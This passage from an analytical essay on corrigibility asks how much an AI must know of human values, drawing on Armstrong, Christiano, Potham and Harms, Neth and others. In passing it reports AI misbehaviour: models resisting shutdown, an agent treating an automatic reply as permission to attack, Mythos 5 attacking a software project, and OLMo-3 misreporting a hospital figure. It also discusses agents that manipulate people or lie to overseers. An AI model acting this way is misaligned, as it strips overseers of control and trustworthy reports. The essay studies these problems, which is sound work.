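Armstrong accepts that an AI could learn to avoid obvious manipulation, such as threats and slanted information. But forbidding particular methods would achieve little if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. He concludes that designers would have to judge such an AI by comparing where it leads people with where they ought to end up, and that this takes almost as much knowledge as a full account of people's values. Designers who had that account could tell the AI to act on it. He does think weaker forms of corrigibility are useful while people are still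 working out what a powerful AI should value.

The more capable an agent is, the more it can influence someone through its choice of information. A clumsy valet might shift a few thousand dollars by accident, but an agent that can predict how the billionaire will react to every possible selection is in effect choosing between wills, intentionally or not.

### What the agent is trying to do

Christiano replied in the discussion of Armstrong's essay that what matters is the agent's purpose. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve, and if it said it was trying to make him believe something, he would object and it would stop. To keep going, it would have to ignore him or lie, and further questions would force it to tell more elaborate lies. Christiano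 hopes that a series of such tests could separate corrigible agents from deceptive ones.

Armstrong thought this improved on other accounts of corrigibility, but pointed out that a manipulative agent can give truthful answers. The valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will. The test also doesn't settle what an agent should do when someone asks it to teach them what to value.

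Rohin Shah also defines corrigibility by motive. On his account, a corrigible agent wants to help, knows that people benefit from understanding its real reasoning, and knows that it could be wrong about what they value. Almost any way of teaching the billionaire about charities could then be corrigible. An agent that emphasises administrative costs is helping him if it does so because he is frugal, but manipulating him if it does so because charities with low costs are easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, the agent would describe the ways it could persuade him and ask which he endorsed.

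These replies greatly reduce what an agent must know to have the right motive, but a well-meaning agent can still steer people by mistake. Another participant in the discussion imagined an honest AI that gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. The AI presents these arguments clearly, answers every question truthfully and convinces its user of something false. Christiano accepts that this could happen, but he considers moral error a separate and less urgent problem. He wants an agent that helps people think in the way they want to be helped.

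Motive still makes a large difference to how far people are likely to drift. Suppose each of 10,000 conversations shifts someone's views by one unit. If an agent pushes in the same direction every time, the total shift is 10,000 units. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the typical total is about 100. Armstrong says that the techniques he has worked on can at best turn manipulation into a random walk. But an honest agent's mistakes may not be random. If it overrates the same kind of argument in every conversation, the shifts add up much as they would if the manipulation were deliberate.

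### Corrigibility as an agent's only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training AI models whose overriding aim is to help a designated principal understand, guide and correct them. Such a model would have no other goal to protect. If its principal told it to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask about the time frame, the permitted methods and whether it should report harm to outsiders.

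In one case that Potham and Harms describe, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether its principal wanted it open. If the agent closes the door by mistake, the principal can open it again and let the food get warm later, but if it leaves the door open by mistake, the food may spoil. It therefore closes the door and tells the principal. The agent only has to know which mistake its principal could undo, so it doesn't compare the value of the food with the value of anything else.

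In another case, a principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent was pursuing its own aim. They also count an agent's refusal to write Holocaust denial for its principal as a failure. A purely corrigible agent needs few moral values of its own because its principal has to supply them. Potham and Harms therefore call for qualified principals, audits and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal says. Those limits are in tension with unconditional deference, since someone other than the principal has to set them.

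Even this agent needs some knowledge of ordinary values. Before it fetches a cup of coffee, it is supposed to check that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind it taking the coffee. An agent that knew nothing about people would have no reason to check these things rather than the position of the spoon. The proposal is therefore much more convincing as a way to avoid specifying precise trade-off rates than as a way to avoid listing what people care about. It is also still a research plan, in which Potham and Harms list training methods and tests but report no results showing that corrigibility survives as models become more capable. Nayebi (2026) similarly regards corrigibility as a promising alternative to encoding all of human morality.

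The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* supports a similar aim without requiring a single goal. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that if a powerful AI optimised the long-term future for slightly wrong values, the result would be almost worthless to people. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely. This depends most on an AI rejecting options such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power. Its reasons could be quite unlike human ones, provided that it rejects those options in the situations it actually meets. He compares such an AI to a program that classifies pictures reliably enough to be useful, although it doesn't see them as people do.

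Carlsmith's standard offers less guidance on ordinary losses. An agent that builds plan C on the council's instructions hasn't deceived anyone or resisted control, but it may have left the town much worse off. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover, and that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He thinks relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, though he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether it could work.

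### Asking only about what affects the plan

A corrigible agent needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking, because a principal who was told every effect of every plan would soon stop reading. Assistance games offer one way. In these games, both the agent and the principal score outcomes by the principal's utility, but only the principal knows that utility. The agent starts with probabilities for the possible trade-off rates and revises them when it sees what the principal does or gets an answer. Asking a question is one of its possible actions, and it asks when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

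In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argue that such an agent asks only about preferences that affect its plan. When the waterworks agent can choose from plans A to D, it has no reason to ask about the river, because D is best at every weight. If only B and C are available, learning the weight is worth 3.2 on average, so the agent should ask unless the town would lose more than that by being asked.

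Plan E makes the calculation more interesting, because it beats D only if 4*w* + 3*v* is under 18, where *w* is the weight on the river and *v* the weight on noise. Suppose each weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, independently of the other. E is then worth 15 on average, so an agent that can't ask should choose D, which is worth 32. E is really the better plan in 13.5% of cases. The agent's possible questions have the following values, before it subtracts the cost of asking:

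| What the agent asks | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The weight on noise | 0 |
| The weight on the river | 0.11 |
| The weight on the river, then the weight on noise if it still matters | 0.81 |
| Whether the town prefers D or E | 0.81 |

How much the town minds noise can affect the decision, but asking about noise alone wouldn't change the agent's choice. Even if the town didn't mind noise at all, the agent would still expect the river damage to make E slightly worse than D. If each question reduces the total value by 0.5, the only single question worth asking is whether the town prefers D or E. If each question reduces it by 1, the agent should choose D without asking anything. An agent can therefore leave some relevant values unknown because asking about them would lose more value than it gained.

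Direct comparisons are less efficient when there are many plans. A principal who took one minute to compare each new plan with the best so far would need almost two years, working nonstop, to get through a million plans. An answer about how much weight the principal gives the river helps with every plan that affects the river. If the weight is between 0 and 10, ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the range would narrow it to within about 0.01. A capable agent would probably use a few such answers to discard most plans and then ask its principal to compare the best ones.

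The weakness of this method is that the agent asks only about what it is uncertain of. The agent that was wrongly sure the river's weight was between 0 and 1 would choose C over B without asking. If it had never considered groundwater, it wouldn't ask about plan F, which buries waste above the town's water supply. Christiano thinks an agent's model of its principal will inevitably be wrong in some respects, which is one reason he prefers an agent that defers to what people want now.

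Potham and Harms want an agent to seek guidance before irreversible or ambiguous decisions. Such an agent would ask about plan F if it recognised that buried waste is hard to recover, even if it had no idea what groundwater was worth. But irreversible actions are common, so to avoid constant interruptions, the agent still has to judge which ones its principal would want to hear about.

### A few values at a time

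Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a principal who keeps replacing the proxy while the agent is free to change everything else. In the worst case, frequent changes don't help, because the agent might do enormous damage to a value the proxy omits, for a tiny gain, before the principal can react. The best result a principal can guarantee against such an agent is no gain, by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

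Theorem 3 therefore assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. The agent may reduce a value the proxy omits, but only to free resources for increasing one the proxy includes. Under this assumption, a proxy with *J* values can be enough for a while. The principal picks the *J* values with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where another unit of the budget would add the most utility. Each must be strictly more sensitive than every value left out. As in Proposition 2, the proxy treats everything else as fixed at its present level.

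According to the theorem, there is then a region around the present state in which any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. Near the starting point, each unit of the budget that the agent moves to a mentioned value adds more utility than is lost elsewhere. The sensitivities change as the agent moves further. In the proof, the guaranteed gain grows in proportion to the size of the move, while the possible error grows with its square, so the gain is larger than the error for small moves but may not be for large ones.

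The website that ranks posts fits this pattern. A value's sensitivity there is 1 divided by twice its level, so revenue starts with a sensitivity of 0.25, engagement with 0.125, and diversity and well-being with about 0.083 each. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement is therefore a good choice at first. By the time all four values reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer applies, so the principal should replace the proxy or stop the agent.

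Neth's example with happiness and beauty, with the budget at 20, shows how much the size of a step matters. Suppose the principal starts with happiness at 2 and beauty at 4, for a utility of 6. Happiness is four times as sensitive as beauty, so the principal rightly tells the agent to increase happiness. Beauty can fall below zero. The outcome depends on how far the agent gets before the principal checks again:

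| Increase in happiness before the next check | Happiness | Beauty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.84 | 6.34 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.2 | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 2.3 | 4.30 | −1.73 | 2.57 |

The proxy was the right choice at the start in every row. The principal gains from a step of 1, breaks even at 2 and loses more than half the original utility at 2.3.

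Proposition 4 turns this into a rule for repeated checks. If the agent moves at a speed below *ε* and the principal updates the proxy every *δ* units of time, the agent moves less than *εδ* between updates. The principal is guaranteed to gain at each step as long as this distance stays within the region from Theorem 3. An agent that changes the world a thousand times faster therefore needs updates a thousand times as often, unless it waits. For example, if a council could supervise a human-speed agent by meeting monthly, it would have to meet about every 43 minutes to supervise the faster agent.

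The guarantee can also stop holding well before the principal reaches the best state. Suppose the website has three values at 2 and the fourth at about 9.4, for a total of 15.4. The three scarce values are equally sensitive, so no pair of them is strictly more sensitive than the rest. If the proxy includes two of them, the agent might increase those two by reducing the third instead of the plentiful fourth.

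The procedure in Proposition 5 avoids this. As described earlier, each proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive value and the agent leaves the rest alone, so it has to take resources from the least sensitive value. The process converges on the best state if the compactness condition holds, utility is concave and the cost function is convex. Concave utility means that a mixture of two states has at least the weighted average of their utilities, and convex cost means that the mixture costs no more than the weighted average of their costs. Together, these conditions ensure that a state where all sensitivities are equal and the budget is fully used is the best one available.

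### What the principal has to measure

The agent in these results needs only a few values at a time, but the principal has to choose which ones. Neth objects that choosing them requires measuring the sensitivity of every value in every state the agent reaches. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and he sees little reason to use a proxy if they can.

Neth's objection to the guarantee is strong, but a principal can often get some of the benefit with less information. Choosing the most sensitive values requires only a ranking, and people can often tell what is scarce without exact measurements. They can also leave plentiful things, such as oxygen, out of the proxy, provided that someone notices before the agent makes them scarce. Noticing in time is easy to arrange when the agent is a power company, but much harder when it is a machine that can alter the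 atmosphere within hours.

Neth suggests a less demanding procedure. The principal gives the agent the best available proxy, watches whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stops the agent if life gets worse. The principal then tries to build a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement on the starting point, but the principal doesn't have to measure each value.

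The principal still has to notice the decline in time and recognise its cause. Neth points out that a proxy's effects may be delayed and that unrelated events, such as natural disasters, can also make things worse. The effect of burning coal on the oceans shows how long the delay can be. If a town waited for fish to die before stopping a polluting agent, it might be too late to save the river.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results and Neth's procedure both depend on the agent letting people change its proxy or switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state. That supports part of Christiano's argument, since accepting shutdown takes much less knowledge of the principal's values.

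### Questions the principal can answer

A principal can fill a gap in the agent's value model only if the principal understands the question. Suppose the agent asks the council to choose between D and E, but the council doesn't realise that E would pollute the river and cause noise. It sees only that E saves 50 and D saves 32, so it picks E. If its weights on avoiding pollution and noise are both 10, the town ends up 52 worse off than with D, which the agent would have chosen without asking.

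The agent could prevent this by describing E's effects on the river and on noise. It doesn't need the weights to do so, but it has to know that the council cares about both. If a plan has thousands of effects, the agent also has to know which ones to put on the first page, so it faces the same problem as the valet choosing photographs. It could let the council request more detail, or let a second agent argue against the plan, but the council's time would still limit how much it could consider.

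Keeping the principal in control gets harder as the agent searches more widely. If the agent looks for the plan its principal would approve of most, it is using approval as a proxy for how good a plan is, so it selects for plans that the principal overrates. Christiano's agent would correct any misunderstanding it noticed, because its principal wants to be informed, but it could not correct an error that they shared.

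A person also has to answer the agent's questions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission to attack. If an agent accepts any answer that lets it continue, its principal has little control, even if the agent asks good questions.

A more capable agent can ask fewer questions if it learns how its principal's trade-off rates change. In the example with happiness and beauty, an agent that knew the value of both would stop at 3.32 each without being told, while one that knew only the current proxy would need to check with its principal before it went too far. An agent that takes larger steps therefore needs either to ask more often, in proportion to its speed, or to have a fuller model of its principal's values.

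Designers can also make the steps smaller. An agent that builds a reservoir can ask the council to approve the site, then the design, and finally the flooding of the valley. At each stage, the council has to judge only the next set of changes, and it can still turn back. This works less well for a plan whose effects appear only once it is complete, or whose early stages make the later ones hard to refuse. Asking also assumes that the council has a preference to report, and it may not have one about a plan unlike anything its members have considered.

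## Whether preferences about new options exist and can be predicted

A council doesn't have time to judge a million plans, but an agent that could predict the council's judgements wouldn't have to ask. The number of relevant values would then matter much less, as long as the agent's predictions improved along with its plans. Christiano expects them to, arguing in *Corrigibility* that an agent becomes less likely to mispredict its overseer as it gets smarter. If developers soon build systems that predict people well enough to be corrigible, he expects superintelligent successors to have the same ability.

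Christiano's examples are easy predictions, such as whether people want a machine to lie to them. To choose between plans B and C, the waterworks agent has to predict how much money this particular town would give up for its river, which is harder.

### What language models know about human values

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, made a related argument in 2023 in *evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. MIRI's researchers had described it as a serious problem to specify a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as most people and its judgments were openly available to anyone who asked, so designers could use them. In his view, the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because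 nobody could write them all down.

Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about these values. Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is getting a value into an AI's preferences, which is harder still when the value is complicated. He said prediction was never the hard part.

MIRI's side also replied that designers could just as well tell an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also short, but it solves very little. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can take part in the AI's own reasoning. The comparison is still useful, because a stranger could tell the waterworks agent not to suffocate anyone but couldn't say what the town would pay for a cleaner river.

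Like Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, later experiments support Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing a value and acting on it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave small open models 248 dilemmas in two forms. One form asked what somebody else should do, and the other put the model in that person's place. In one dilemma, a hospital administrator has to report the average emergency wait, which is 38 minutes. The hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless the figure is under 30. OLMo-3, one of the models, judged that the administrator should report 38, but when it played the administrator, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

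OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. Two other models shared the same Llama 3.1 base but had different later training, and only one of them showed this gap between judgement and action. The difference therefore seems to come from their later training rather than from what the base model knew.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Reblitz-Richardson found that models acted more in line with their judgements if they first reasoned about the stakes. But when following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 towards following it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) found that the gap between stated values and actions persisted even when models reasoned explicitly.

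### Predicting people in general and one person in particular

Barnett's claim about knowledge holds up well for people on average. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten language models and 47 Americans dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each possible action expressed a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The rates at which the models chose each value correlated at 0.99 with the human average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

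The participants differed from one another far more than the models did. The correlation between two participants' choices ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models agreed almost perfectly. Some participants had nearly opposite priorities, so an agent that followed the average of everyone's priorities would serve some of them badly.

An agent that knew more about its principal might predict their preferences better. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this with "digital twins", which are language models given a real person's answers to over 500 questions and asked to answer new ones as that person would. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated was only about 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.734 for the same model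 without personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

A correlation of 0.20 can be too weak to affect a decision. Suppose an agent guesses the weight a town gives the river, and is right one time in five and otherwise picks a random number from 0 to 10. If towns' weights are spread evenly over that range, the guesses correlate with the true weights at 0.2. The agent should pick C over B only if it expects a weight below 4. But even when its guess is 0, the expected weight is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, so using the guesses can't do better than always picking B. If it guessed right half the time, its guesses would be worth 0.9 on average, compared with 3.2 for knowing the weight.

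Peng and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1, so these figures may improve, though they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did no better. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting personality from people's writing. Many models had a low average error only because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of people.

Christiano's claim implies that predictions should improve with capability. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) measured how well models of different sizes predict survey answers and behaviour in experiments. They found that most predictions improved as the models grew. But they don't expect scale alone to improve predictions on at least a third of the behavioural tasks, including some that involve attitudes to risk or differences between individuals. General ability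 explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted opinions in Canada, but only 6% for Pakistan, which the models' training data covers much less. As an agent grows, it may therefore learn much less about one small town than about well-documented populations.

*SimBench* (2025) also found that larger models were better at predicting how groups of people respond, although the best scored only 40.8 out of 100. Letting models reason for longer didn't help. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that bigger models were often worse on security and privacy, with OpenAI's smaller models averaging 60.3 and its larger ones 56.5. It suggests that capable models may struggle to imitate hasty decisions. This is only weak evidence against Christiano, because someone who carelessly reuses a password may still want an agent to choose a better one.

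Models can also be consistent without being right. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models what people prefer in flights, restaurants and products. Each model gave stable answers, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. A town that relied on one model's stable predictions might not notice that another model would have predicted something else.

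Unprecedented plans raise a further problem because nobody has recorded how people react to them. People tend to stick with the default option. The digital twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known published experiment, but not in a newly designed experiment that tested for it. Peng and colleagues think the twins had probably learned the published result in training. A model may therefore seem to predict people well because its training data included similar cases, and do worse when there are none.

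### Preferences that depend on the question

All these tests assume that people have preferences to predict. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them, even for simple bets. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) describes an experiment on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino, where 44 volunteers played 53 complete games with their own money.

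Players first chose between bets in pairs. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small win, and the other a small chance of a large one. For example, a player could choose between

- a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips, otherwise losing 3
- a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 chips, otherwise losing 21.

Both bets are worth 7 chips on average. Later the players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The dealer then made a random offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the player had to play it. Under these rules, nobody could gain by naming a dishonest price.

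Among the favourable pairs, players chose the safer bet 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they then put a higher price on the riskier one. Players who chose the riskier bet put a higher price on the safer one in only 25 of 255 cases (10%). The pattern also appeared with unfavourable bets, which players would pay to avoid.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little for the odds. The size of the prize has less influence when people choose between two bets. Careless mistakes are a poor explanation for this mismatch between prices and choices. After a related experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the same bet all three times, even though he had offered 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the bet he turned down. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) report that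 several other researchers have found such reversals.

An agent could predict both of the student's answers perfectly and still not know which bet to get him. Greater capability doesn't solve this problem, and it gives the agent more control over the result if the agent chooses how to ask. The waterworks agent could ask the council to put a price on the river or to compare plans D and E directly. Both methods would lead to the same plan if the council's preferences were fixed. If they aren't, asking about money may lead to a different plan by drawing the council's attention to savings.

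The casino results are limited evidence about larger choices, because the two bets in a pair had equal average value and players lost little by being inconsistent. For something as serious as suffocation, nobody's view depends on how someone phrases the question. But these were ordinary bets, and seven of the players worked as dealers in Las Vegas. If people can lack a settled preference about something so familiar, they are probably even less likely to have one about a plan unlike anything they know.

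### Teaching the billionaire about charity

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong's billionaire is in this position when he asks his valet to teach him what makes a charity good. Suppose the valet can predict him perfectly, and knows that he would give to an efficient local hospice after an evening spent on administrative costs, but would fund a campaign against factory farming after an evening on animal suffering. The billionaire would be grateful for either lesson and stand by his decision. The valet can't use these predictions to choose which lesson to give, because the billionaire has no earlier preference that settles it.

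Some of the vagueness may be about facts. If the billionaire mainly wants to save lives, the valet can find out which charity saves the most. Armstrong allows for this, and says an AI could learn how a person's values depend on evidence nobody has seen yet. The AI could also aim for any outcome within an acceptable range. But the charities that fit the billionaire's ideas differ greatly, so a range that includes them all leaves most of the choice to the valet.

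A new plan can put a town in the same position. Suppose the agent finds plan K, which saves 60 and replaces everything living in the river with engineered microbes that keep the water cleaner than ever. The town has always wanted its river to be both clean and alive, but it has never had to distinguish between the two because every clean river it knew was full of life. A value model with a single entry for river quality was good enough for every earlier plan. K scores higher than D in that model on both savings and river quality.

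The council might come to see the lifeless river as no loss or as a terrible one, depending on who briefs it and in what order. In the earlier examples, the town had a true weight, and the agent's ignorance of it led to measurably worse results. Here no such weight exists until the council forms a view, so a question from the agent may help create the preference it is meant to reveal.

### Dai and Christiano on value drift

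Wei Dai and Christiano discussed this problem in the comments on Armstrong's essay. Dai imagined an honest AI that persuades its user of something false because it overrates certain moral arguments. He asked whether such an AI should defer to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is after it.

Christiano answered "Definitely current user", because only then would the agent's errors tend to correct themselves. Dai objected that this lets the target move, because once the AI has convinced the user of something, deferring to him no longer brings the AI back towards his earlier view.

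Suppose each conversation accidentally raises the town's weight on savings by 0.1. If the agent always uses the latest weight, the weight will have risen by 10 after a hundred conversations. If something removed half of the accumulated shift after each conversation, the weight would never end up more than 0.1 above where it started. But an agent that always reversed shifts in people's preferences would also undo changes of mind that they were glad of.

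Dai worried that even small errors about how people want their values to change could grow into large ones. People may also have little idea of this themselves, as in the charity case, and the AI's own habits would then largely determine the result. He wanted an AI that was at least as competent at moral reasoning as at science, technology and persuasion.

Christiano agreed that AI might be unevenly capable. He expects it to have a greater advantage over people at tasks with rapid feedback, and he links this unevenness to moral and philosophical competence. A test can show within seconds whether code works, but people may take generations to recognise a moral mistake. An agent could therefore become very good at finding plans like K well before it could help anyone decide whether to want them.

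But Christiano didn't think an aligned AI had to remove all moral error. People who need a quick answer to a moral question may get it wrong with or without an AI's help. He wanted people to be no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way, and he expected an aligned agent to be as careful as they would be about irreversible commitments and value drift. Dai replied that such caution might not work well if other fields were advancing very fast.

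They also disagreed about how unusual the danger is. Dai expected most or all dealings between people to pass through superintelligent AIs once such AIs exist. Christiano accepted that AI would affect values more than past changes had, but pointed out that an aligned AI would try to limit the disruption. He found it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries had shifted people's values in unendorsed ways more than AI will. Neither had data to settle this, but they agreed that an agent can be corrigible without solving the problem of value drift.

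### Leaving unsettled questions open

Christiano's point about irreversible commitments suggests a strategy for plans like K. The agent carries out only plans that leave unsettled questions open for people to decide later. It then doesn't need people to have already formed preferences about those questions, and it doesn't need to predict what they will prefer.

Suppose that after a year of debate, the council is equally likely to see a lifeless river as no loss or as a loss of 100. K will then be worth either 60 or −40, an average of 10, while D is worth 32 either way. If the town builds D now and can still switch to K later, it gets 60 half the time and 32 the other half, an average of 46. That is 36 more than building K at once and 14 more than committing to D permanently. The town should build D and decide about K later if the delay and the second round of construction would reduce the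 value by less than 14.

Postponement works best when a good plan is available that leaves the question open, waiting does little harm and people use the time to think. The agent also has to notice that there is a question. Because it has a single entry for the river, it would rate K above D in every respect and have no reason to wait. A general rule against irreversible changes, such as Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, could prevent the mistake, since the river's original life would be hard to restore. But the agent would still have to judge which lost possibilities matter.

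A physically reversible plan can also settle the question by changing what people want. The town might try the microbes in one stream and keep that stream's fish in tanks so they could be returned. Twenty years later, most residents might prefer the clear, empty stream they grew up with and stop maintaining the tanks. An agent that considered only physical possibilities would count every option as still open after the trial, even though the trial had decided the matter by changing residents' preferences. It is hard to say whether the town would have made a mistake or learned what it liked.

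### When waiting decides the matter

Sometimes no available plan leaves the question open. If a disease is already killing everything in the river, a council that debates for ten years will end up with a lifeless river and without K's savings. If a town upstream releases the same microbes and they drift down, the choice is lost downstream even if an agent there was careful to preserve it. Dai's concern about fast progress applies here, because waiting preserves a choice only until other people or events remove it.

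The ageing billionaire has the same problem. If he dies still thinking about what makes a charity good, with his will unchanged, his relatives will inherit and the charities may get nothing. His valet can't stay neutral by refusing to teach him, because refusing favours the relatives.

A smaller commitment can sometimes postpone the larger decision. The council could pay to breed the river's fish elsewhere while it debates. The billionaire could leave his money to a foundation, which would commit it to charity without choosing which one. Each step needs only an existing preference, for keeping the fish alive or for giving to charity. But somebody still has to make the remaining decision. The foundation's trustees may have ideas as vague as the billionaire's, and if they ask the valet to teach them what makes a charity good, he will have as much influence over them as he had over the billionaire.
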